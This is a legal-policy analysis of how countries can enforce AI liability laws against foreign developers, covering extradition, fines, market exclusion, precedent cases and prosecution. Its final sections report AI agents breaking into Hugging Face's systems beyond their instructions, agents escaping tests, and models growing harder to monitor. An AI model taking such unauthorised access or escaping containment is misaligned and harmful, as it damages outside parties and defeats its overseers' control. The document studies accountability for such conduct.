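ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) points out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critical post on the European Law Blog, says the ruling opens an enforcement gap, and a company could indeed move a case by opening an office during an investigation. In the court's defence, the EU's data protection board had published guidance to the same effect in 2019, and OpenAI would otherwise have faced separate regulators in every country. The Irish regulator could still take up the breaches. A regulator in the Garante's position should decide quickly or hand over the whole file.

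The Garante had more effect before it fined anyone. In March 2023, it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### Extradition

A company cannot be extradited, so a foreign prosecutor seeking extradition must charge a person. A typical extradition treaty requires that the offence be punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. The requesting country must also supply evidence, and it can normally try the suspect only for the offences covered by the extradition.

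Dual criminality requires the suspect's conduct to be a crime in both countries, even if they call the offence by different names. In 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, after American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that her conduct would not have been a crime in Canada, which had no comparable sanctions on Iran. The judge rejected that argument in 2020 because lying to a bank in a way that puts it at risk is fraud in Canada too. Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with the prosecutors.

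That approach would help a country whose AI offence looks like ordinary hacking or fraud. The failure-to-prevent offence that Australia is considering may have no American equivalent, because the main American hacking statute requires intent.

Nationality is another obstacle to extradition. The United States and Britain extradite their own citizens, but China and Russia generally do not. Brazil generally does not extradite citizens by birth, and Germany and France generally do not extradite their citizens outside the EU. Some countries that refuse will prosecute the person at home, but this is unlikely if the government approves of what the person did. Under the European arrest warrant, EU countries normally surrender their own nationals to each other, and they do not check dual criminality for serious computer crime.

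Even an extradition request that meets the formal tests can fail. In 2018, England's High Court refused to extradite Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government systems, to the United States, partly because of the risk to his health. An arrest warrant still limits where a person can travel, because he has to avoid every country that might hand him over, and this is a serious restriction for the head of a company that sells worldwide.

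### Assets, representatives and access to the market

A government doesn't need a foreign court if the developer has something valuable within its reach. A Munich court can seize the developer's German bank account and order German customers to pay the patient what they owe the developer. A court can also question the developer's local staff and, in some countries, punish them for disobeying its orders.

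The EU's AI Act requires many foreign developers to appoint a local representative, who keeps documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A representative gives regulators a local contact, but not necessarily any assets to collect from. In 2021, a London judge held that a claimant could not sue a company's data protection representative in the company's place. A strict liability statute could make the representative liable up to a fixed sum and require it to carry insurance.

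Brazil went further in a dispute with X, which closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 while resisting orders to remove accounts. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes then had the site blocked and took about $3 million from Brazilian accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, another of Elon Musk's businesses. X appointed a representative, complied with the orders and returned in October. Critics objected that Starlink was a separate company, the defence that had protected Chevron's money in Canada.

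Excluding a developer from a market can also work when it has no local assets, provided it wants access to that market. South Korea suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025, and they resumed in April after the company changed its privacy practices. DeepSeek did not satisfy Italy's regulator, the Garante, which issued an order against the two Chinese companies that run the service (Garante, 2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum considers the chatbot effectively excluded from the Italian market. Exclusion protects most Italians from careless handling of their data, but it would not stop an AI agent in China from hacking into an Italian hospital.

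Governments can also pressure the companies a developer depends on. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies or advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. Byrne thinks Ofcom may try to have 4chan blocked and says users would get around the block with VPNs. Some would, but casual visitors may not bother.

Payment companies can be more effective than courts. In December 2020, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on Pornhub over illegal videos, and within days the site removed millions of uploads from unverified users. A cloud provider could stop a developer's model even faster by cutting off the developer's access to its servers. But a private company can do this without a hearing, and may do it to a business that has broken no law, so a statute should require a court order except in an emergency.

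### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand information, test the model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Courts in every member country must enforce the Commission's fines, so a company with bank accounts and customers in the EU has little chance of avoiding payment.

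The Commission used the new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

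In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers yet. Three European nonprofits, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, want it to use the full sequence of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also worry that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks the first three to six months will set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).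 Four months of questions without a penalty is not long for a new regulator, and the Rome judgment shows that a procedural flaw can undo a fine.

The size of a fine also has a practical limit, because a developer may leave the market rather than pay. Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, €6 billion of it in the EU. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, a fifth of its annual EU revenue, so it would almost certainly pay and remain in the market. A small developer that earns €100 million worldwide but only €2 million in the EU could face a €15 million fine, more than seven years of its EU revenue. If it had few assets there, it would probably leave without paying.

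### Three kinds of target

These methods have very different effects on a large American company, a Chinese developer with no assets or operations abroad, and a model whose weights are already public.

| Method | American developer with EU revenue | Chinese developer without assets abroad | Open-weight model already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private judgment | Collectable in the EU, and usually in the US | Depends on a Chinese court | May make the publisher pay, but copies keep working |
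| Regulator's fine | Collectable in the EU | Mostly uncollectable | Collectable only if the publisher has local assets |
| Criminal charge | Possible extradition, if the conduct is a crime in the US | No extradition from China; restricts travel | Useful mainly against someone who misuses the model |
| Local representative | Supplies documents and receives orders | Only if the developer appoints one | Often not required |
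| Blocking or market exclusion | Large loss of revenue | Strongest method, if the developer wants the market | Can keep it out of commercial products, not off private computers |
| Payment and cloud providers | Strong, but often the developer's own business partners | Works if the developer uses foreign providers | Hosts can delete their copies, but others will remain |

Chinese courts have recognised some American and German money judgments when satisfied that the other country would recognise Chinese ones. A private claimant might therefore have a better chance of enforcing a judgment in China than a foreign regulator would of enforcing a fine, although neither should count on it. If the developer sells access through a European reseller, pursuing the reseller is easier.

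Because nobody can recall published weights, enforcement has to concentrate on people who use or sell the model within the country. Strict liability might still deter the next publication if the publisher has assets that a court can reach. A law that depends on enforcement after release will work badly for open weights, so a legislature that considers a model too dangerous to publish has to act before publication.

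### American objections and shield laws

The Trump administration regards many European rules as attacks on American companies. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped write the EU's internet rules, from entering the United States. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its Digital Markets Act in 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Even if the EU won in court, it might have to weigh a fine on an American developer against the cost of new tariffs.

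Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would do more than let American courts refuse to collect foreign fines. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, says either would remove the immunity of foreign "censors" and let Americans sue them in federal court. Contreras dismissed 4chan's suit because of that immunity, so 4chan could sue again if either bill passed. But if it won damages, it would have much the same trouble collecting them as Ofcom has with its fines. A British court would be most unlikely to enforce the judgment, so 4chan would have to find British government assets in the United States that it could lawfully seize.

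Congress passed a narrower shield in 2010, a law that stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet American standards for protecting speech. Other countries have used shields against the United States. A 1980 British law lets British companies recover part of the multiple damages they have paid in American antitrust cases, and a 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions.

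Developers would have to stretch the free speech argument to use it against an AI liability law. A rule about what a chatbot may say raises the same issue as 4chan's dispute, and a duty to publish safety reports might count as compelled speech. But a judgment for a patient whose records an AI agent deleted has little to do with speech. If Congress wants a law that shields only against foreign censorship, it should state in the law that compensation for physical injury or damage to computers is not affected.

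Europeans reply that a company that does business in Europe must obey European law, just as European companies obey American law in the United States. Ofcom compares its rules to toy safety rules, which bar foreign companies from selling unsafe toys to British children, and says it does not tell platforms what to show people in other countries. American practice also supports the European position. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Much of the conduct took place in Europe, but the bank could not do without access to the dollar.

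The toy comparison fits a chatbot on sale in London but not an agent that escapes from a test in San Francisco and damages a British hospital, because nobody sold the agent in Britain. The Americans' complaint about foreign interference is also much weaker in that case, since the British would be seeking compensation for damage that an American company's software did in their country.

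## How the first cases under new technology laws went

The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models only in August 2026, and the ARCH Act is a model bill, so anyone planning a first case under a new AI law has to learn from cases about earlier technologies. Prosecutors and regulators have applied new laws, or stretched old ones, to hackers, e-book software, automated cars and social networks, and prosecutors lost several of the best-known cases.

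### Charging hackers with forgery

Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's ID numbers and passwords to get into Prestel, an early online information service run by British Telecom. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on other customers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill. Britain had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981.

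A forger has to make a "false instrument", such as a fake cheque. The 1981 Act extended this to a disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored". Prosecutors argued that the two men made a false instrument whenever they typed in someone else's password, because part of the Prestel computer briefly held the password while checking it. They did not explain this clearly at the trial, and after they had presented their evidence, the judge had to ask them what the instrument was. The jury convicted both men in April 1986.

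The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987. It pointed out that, on the prosecution's theory, the part of the computer that the hackers deceived was also the false instrument that deceived it. It also remarked that if hacking ought to be a crime, Parliament should make it one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon held that a computer has "recorded or stored" information only if it keeps the information for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later.

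Five days after the Lords' ruling, a minister told Parliament that the government was waiting for a report from the Law Commission, which reviews English law (Hansard, 1988). After the report came out in 1989, Michael Colvin, a member of Parliament, introduced the bill that became the Computer Misuse Act, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. The Act came into force on August 29, 1990, more than two years after the ruling.

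Some lawyers think even that was too quick. MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, argues that Parliament should have gathered better evidence first. He points out that soon after the Act came into force, the Court of Appeal upheld another hacker's conviction under the ordinary law of criminal damage. Gold and Schifreen had also altered data, so prosecutors might have succeeded by charging them with criminal damage instead. But that charge would not have covered a hacker who only looked around.

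### One computer or two

MacEwan calls *R v Cropp* the first prosecution under the new Act. Sean Cropp went back to a former employer to buy goods and, while the sales assistant was away, keyed a 70% discount into the shop's computer. Prosecutors charged him with gaining unauthorised access in order to commit a further offence.

The Act covers a person who causes "a computer" to perform a function in order to reach data "held in any computer". The trial judge thought this required the defendant to use one computer to get into another. Cropp was acquitted in 1991 because he had used only one. On that reading, the Act would not have applied to an employee who sat down at a colleague's computer and read her files.

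The Attorney General referred the point to the Court of Appeal, which held in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1991)* in June 1992 that one computer is enough for the offence. Such a ruling settles the law for later cases but does not undo the acquittal. The court could correct the narrow reading of the Computer Misuse Act in about a year because the Act's words already covered what Cropp had done, whereas the gap in the law after *Gold* could only be filled by new legislation.

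### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the early internet. Morris wanted to expose weak security and designed the worm to use little computing time. Before copying itself onto a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would defeat this check with a false "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a "yes".

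Morris's worm copied itself far too often, crashing computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

A 1986 amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access.

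The appeals court disagreed in March 1991. In *U.S. v. Morris*, Newman (1991) compared the provision with the 1984 version, which had required knowledge for both the access and the damage. The 1986 version required intent only for the access. Morris had plainly meant his worm to enter other people's machines, so it did not matter that he had not meant to crash them.

Morris also had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and he argued that he had only exceeded his authority to use the network. Newman replied that Morris had used a flaw in the email program to get into other computers, not to send email. His worm also guessed passwords. A similar question could arise over the guest entrance to Australia's Medicare portal, which may have been open to everyone, but only for certain purposes.

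The judge sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress later rewrote the provision, which now treats intentional damage, reckless damage and other damage separately.

The ruling would help a prosecutor if a developer deliberately sent an agent into someone else's system and the agent did more damage than expected. It would help much less if an agent broke out of a test, because the developer never intended the access. Newman quotes a Senate committee as saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and a developer would describe a badly isolated test in roughly those terms.

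### A Russian company in a Californian court

In July 2001, the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov gave a talk on e-book security at a convention in Las Vegas. The FBI arrested him as he was about to return to Moscow, according to WordDisk's *United States v. Elcom Ltd*. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed copying restrictions from Adobe e-books. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the sale of tools for getting around such restrictions. Prosecutors charged Sklyarov and the company but later dropped the charges against Sklyarov, who agreed to testify.

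ElcomSoft's *Reply to Government's Opposition to Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2002) argued that the internet is a place outside United States territory, and that any violation had happened there or in Russia. Judge Whyte rejected this in a few sentences in *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2002), pointing out that ElcomSoft had offered the program from a server in the United States, that a buyer in California had obtained a copy, and that an American business had received the payments. He therefore did not have to decide whether the statute applies abroad. In *U.S. v. Elcom Ltd* (2002), he also rejected the company's constitutional objections.

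The jury nevertheless acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. The statute makes selling such a tool a crime only if the seller acts wilfully. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the product was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. ElcomSoft had stopped selling the program soon after Adobe complained. WordDisk's statement that the company was not guilty "under the applicable jurisdiction" is misleading, because the company had already lost its jurisdiction argument.

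The following year, a Los Angeles jury convicted a man under the same statute for selling altered satellite television cards. He would have found it harder to claim that he thought his business was legal. A foreign software company can make that claim more easily, especially if its product is lawful at home. A foreign AI developer could make it too if a new criminal law required wilfulness.

### A company with eight employees

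Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees, was the first company convicted under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. In September 2008, one of its geologists, 27-year-old Alexander Wright, was taking soil samples in a pit in Gloucestershire about 3.5 metres deep when its unsupported sides collapsed and killed him.

The Act was meant to solve a problem that arose mostly in prosecuting much larger companies. Under the old law, prosecutors could convict a company of manslaughter only if they proved that a very senior individual was personally guilty. Their case against the ferry company P&O collapsed in 1990 for this reason, although 193 people had died when its ship *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized. The new Act lets a jury consider how a company's senior managers as a group organised its work.

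Cotswold's prosecutors hardly needed that change, because one director, Peter Eaton, ran the company and had overseen the digging. They also charged him with manslaughter, but a judge halted that case because Eaton was seriously ill. The jury convicted the company in February 2011, nearly three years after the Act came into force.

The judge fined Cotswold £385,000, more than its annual turnover, and gave it ten years to pay. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine and accepted that it might put the company out of business. Most companies convicted since then have also been small or medium-sized, so it is still unclear how well the Act works against a large company with many layers of management.

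### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but had spent much of the trip looking at her phone.

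Arizona had encouraged companies to test automated cars there, but it had no special criminal law for deaths the cars caused, so prosecutors had to use the ordinary law. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

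The investigators called Vasquez's inattention the probable cause of the crash, but they also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. Vasquez was the simpler target for prosecutors because a camera in the car had filmed her looking down. To convict Uber, they would have had to show that a series of decisions about software and staffing amounted to a crime. Uber settled a civil claim with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

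A legislature can shift responsibility in advance, as Britain did with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act, which is not yet fully in force, generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, and makes a company answer to a regulator instead. It would not have protected Vasquez, who was supervising an unfinished system. An engineer assigned to watch an AI agent during a test could end up in a similar position.

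### The first big European fines

European regulators began with much larger companies. The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, and noyb, the privacy group that later filed the criminal complaint against Clearview, complained about Google the same day. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million on January 21, 2019. It found that Google had scattered important information across several documents and had not obtained valid consent for personalised advertising, partly because a consent box was already ticked.

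Google argued that only the Irish regulator could lead the case, because its European headquarters were in Dublin. The French authority replied that the Dublin office did not yet make the decisions about the data processing in question. Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data the same week the authority issued its fine, too late to affect the case. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

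OpenAI later won in Rome with much the same argument. The French authority had avoided that problem by finishing its case in less than eight months.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has applied to the largest ones since August 2023. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act on December 5, 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. It objected to three practices:

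- X sold blue check marks, which had once shown that it had verified an account, to anyone who paid;
- its public database of advertisements was inadequate;
- it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

The Commission left its more contentious investigation, into illegal content and disinformation, for later. American officials still called the fine an attack on free speech, and the visa ban on Thierry Breton followed within three weeks. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

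### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act became law in the United States in May 2025 and made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated forgeries. About five weeks later, on June 23, prosecutors charged James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, according to A&E.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He harassed at least six women with real and forged nude images, sent forged videos of one of them to her colleagues, and made sexual images of local children. In April 2026, he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. A judge sentenced him to 15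 years in prison in September, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

K99.1FM's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* quotes the U.S. Attorney crediting the new law. But the harassment began in December 2024, so most of it happened before the Act existed. The Act's maximum sentence is two years for an offence against an adult and three years for an offence against a child, so most of the 15 years presumably came from the older offences. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no appeals court considered what counts as a digital forgery or whether the ban is compatible with free speech. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any maker of the AI tools he used.

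By mid-June, the Justice Department had announced another criminal case and seized two web domains that published forged images, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). The department shared its evidence with France under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. French investigators ran their own case and arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges. The United States therefore did not need extradition, which France would probably have refused if the suspect was French.

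### The cases compared

In the table, the years run from the date the law took effect to the first verdict, guilty plea or fine.

| Case | Law and start date | Disputed point | First outcome | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and Schifreen, two hackers | Forgery and Counterfeiting Act, October 1981 | Whether a password held for a moment is a "false instrument" | Convicted, April 1986 | 4.5 | Convictions quashed; Computer Misuse Act 1990 |
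| Morris, a student | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as amended October 1986 | Whether he had to intend the damage | Convicted, January 1990 | 3.3 | Upheld in 1991; Congress rewrote the provision |
| Cropp, a customer | Computer Misuse Act, August 1990 | Whether the offence needs two computers | Acquitted, 1991 | About 1 | Appeal court corrected the reading in 1992 |
| ElcomSoft, a Russian company | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, October 1998 | Jurisdiction, then wilfulness | Acquitted, December 2002 | 4.1 | Conviction of a different defendant in 2003 |
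| Cotswold Geotechnical, eight employees | Corporate Manslaughter Act, April 2008 | Whether the company's failings were gross | Convicted, February 2011 | 2.9 | Fine upheld; mostly smaller companies convicted since |
| Vasquez, Uber's safety driver | No new law | Who was criminally responsible | Guilty plea, July 2023 | 5.4 from the crash | Probation; Uber not prosecuted |
| Google | GDPR, May 2018 | Valid consent; which country's regulator | €50 million fine, January 2019 | 0.7 | Upheld in 2020 |
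| X | Digital Services Act, August 2023 for the largest platforms | Misleading design and transparency | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 2.3 | Court challenge |
| Strahler, an individual | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | None, because he pleaded guilty | Guilty plea, April 2026 | 0.9 | 15-year sentence; domain seizures |

### Patterns in the first cases

A defendant in a first case can dispute the meaning of any word in the statute, because no court has interpreted it yet. The meaning of "stored" decided Gold and Schifreen's appeal, and the meaning of "a computer" decided Cropp's trial. Defendants could similarly dispute "violation" and "development, training, and release" in the ARCH Act. A legislature can remove some of these ambiguities by asking defence lawyers to look for them in the draft before it becomes law.

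Both foreign companies in the table that contested jurisdiction lost on that point, but both had done business in the country concerned. ElcomSoft had American customers and Google had millions of French users. We can infer little from these cases about a developer whose agent causes harm in a country where the developer sells nothing. ElcomSoft's main defence was its state of mind, which would not help a developer in a civil claim under strict liability.

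Prosecutors won convictions against a student, a tiny company, a driver and a man who tormented his former girlfriends, while European regulators fined Google and X. One reason for the difference is that prosecutors usually start with a death or a complaint and need proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they look for the person whose guilt is easiest to show. Regulators can start with the company that affects the most people and choose a breach visible on its website. If a legislature leaves enforcement of a new AI law to prosecutors alone, the first defendant could easily be a user or a small deployer.

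The fines were not proportional to the defendants' wealth. Cotswold's was more than its annual turnover, while Google's was about 0.05% of its annual turnover, although the GDPR allowed up to 4%. A fine that small will not by itself change a large company's decisions, but Google also had to change how it asked for consent.

The cases that ended quickly had simple facts or a guilty plea. Authoritative interpretations took longer because they came on appeal, which added 14 months in Morris's case and 17 in Google's. Businesses may have to follow a new AI law for several years before they know what its disputed terms mean.

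### Why famous cases are a poor guide

Lawyers remember these nine cases because something unusual happened, such as a surprising acquittal, a new legal question or a rich defendant. Routine convictions rarely become well known, so the nine cases are not a random sample.

British hacking law shows how misleading early cases can be. Cropp's acquittal was followed in 1993 by the trial of Paul Bedworth, a teenager who had got into dozens of computers. His lawyers argued that he was addicted to computing. The judge told the jurors that this was no defence, but they acquitted him anyway, according to SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act*. In 2005, a court threw out a case against a teenager who had bombarded his former employer with emails, reasoning that an email server is designed to receive emails. A higher court reversed that decision, and he pleaded guilty.

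The Computer Misuse Act was more successful than those cases suggest. MacEwan reports that between 1990 and 2006, prosecutors in England and Wales brought proceedings against 214 people mainly for offences under the Act, and courts convicted 161 of them (75%). Two other members of Bedworth's hacking group pleaded guilty and went to prison for six months, but his acquittal attracted much more attention.

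Claims that a case was the first under a new technology law need checking. EFF's *UK court acquits teenage hacker* calls Bedworth's trial the first major case of its type. But in July 1991, when Colvin, whose bill had become the Computer Misuse Act, asked how many convictions there had been, the government reported one, with two fines of £450, in a rarely discussed case (Hansard, 1991). Morris is often credited as the first person convicted under the 1986 American law, but a teenage hacker, Herbert Zinn, had been convicted in 1989. Regulators in Portugal, Austria and Germany had imposed smaller GDPR fines before France fined Google. Strahler's prosecutors announced that he was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, but ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* says only that he may be.

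Conviction rates have the opposite bias, because prosecutors tend to drop weak cases before charging anyone. The British figures cover only about 13 defendants a year, and MacEwan thinks prosecutors brought too few cases. *Computer misuse offences* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) adds that businesses are reluctant to report attacks that reveal their weaknesses to customers. A company hacked by an AI agent may keep quiet for the same reason, and a developer that settles privately can also keep its case out of the statistics.

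## Bringing a first public case against an AI developer

No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier developer over something its model did without instructions. A prosecutor who wanted to charge OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in would have detailed evidence of what the agents did. But hacking offences also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to break into Hugging Face.

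Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

A prosecutor could look for an employee who knew enough, charge an offence that requires only recklessness, attribute fault to the company as a whole, or use an offence that requires no mens rea. A state can also sue in a civil court, as California did in November.

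### What the staff knew

The Justice Department tells prosecutors who use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider charging these incidents under the Act as it stands.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

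- A user tells an agent to hack someone. The agent is a tool, and the user has the necessary intent.
- A user gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking. A court would have to decide whether the break-in was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it.
- An agent does something that neither its developer nor its user anticipated. Intent is then very hard to prove.

The Hugging Face case is somewhere between the last two, because OpenAI told its models to hack but not to hack Hugging Face. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 does not help much. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which mainly describes the first situation, and it does not change the offence.

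A prosecutor could also argue wilful blindness. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks developers can no longer claim ignorance, because their agents have now hacked outsiders several times. That is a good argument that developers know the risk, but it does not prove anyone knew about a particular break-in. Similarly, a haulage company that knows some of its drivers will speed does not knowingly break the limit on a given night.

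### Recklessness

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab. Recklessness normally has a less strict definition, consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, which is closer to what California accuses OpenAI of doing. Calo also thinks it should be easier to prove that a developer could have anticipated an incident now that such incidents have begun to happen.

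The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already contains a recklessness standard. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a prosecutor could plausibly use it against a company that switched off a hacking model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks.

But that provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the access is not enough. It would cover a hacker who deliberately entered a hospital's server and then recklessly crashed it, but OpenAI's staff did not deliberately enter Hugging Face's servers.

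Neither of the two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite shows that a developer intends access when its agent picks a target against the developer's wishes. Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 civil case, Porsche meant to send its customers' cars the software update that allegedly damaged them.

The three lawyers also advise companies to record their reasons before they weaken a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same analysis could help the prosecution if it shows that managers understood the danger and went ahead without good reason.

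If someone died, prosecutors could charge manslaughter instead of hacking. In 2020, the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected power line started a wildfire. The charge did not require proof that the company meant to start the fire. A developer could face a similar charge if its agent shut down a hospital's ventilators. However, prosecutors would need to prove much worse carelessness than a civil claimant would.

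### Attributing fault to the company

American courts generally hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that this liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that an AI system has no intent in the criminal-law sense.

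Calling the system an "agent" does not help much either. Dickinson Wright notes that the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This helps a civil claimant, because the company cannot deny responsibility for its own tool, but it is less useful to a prosecutor, who needs a guilty mind to attribute to the company.

A prosecutor might try to combine what different employees knew, for example if one engineer knew that a test had a route to the internet and another knew that the model had escaped before. A federal appeals court allowed employees' knowledge to be combined this way in a 1987 case against a bank. But the approach works better for proving knowledge than intent, and courts have been reluctant to find criminal intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent people.

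Australia's Criminal Code is more helpful to prosecutors, who can prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. They would still have to show that an employee, agent or officer carried out the physical part of the crime, and an Australian court would have to decide whether software can be an "agent". If the court decided it cannot, prosecutors would have to rely on what the company's staff did.

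A legislature could adopt Ohm's substitution and treat an AI agent's act as if an employee had done it deliberately. Companies are already held responsible for some employees who disobey instructions, so the idea is not absurd. But a developer could then be guilty of an intentional crime that it had worked hard to prevent.

### Dotterweich, Park and crimes without mens rea

Some offences require no mens rea at all. The best-known American examples concern food and medicine.

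Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury convicted only Dotterweich, although nobody had proved that he knew anything was wrong. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. It reasoned that an executive in a responsible position could protect the public from dangers that customers could not protect themselves against.

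*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. He asked his subordinates to deal with the problem, but a second inspection still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, unless he was powerless to prevent it.

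Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. A legislature could similarly make it a minor offence for an executive to be in charge of testing an AI agent that breaks into an outsider's computer. This would be close to strict liability, because an honest and fairly careful executive could be guilty. Supporters could argue that the executive, unlike a hacked hospital, can order better isolation of the agent. Critics could reply that capable people might refuse to take charge of safety if they risked a criminal record.

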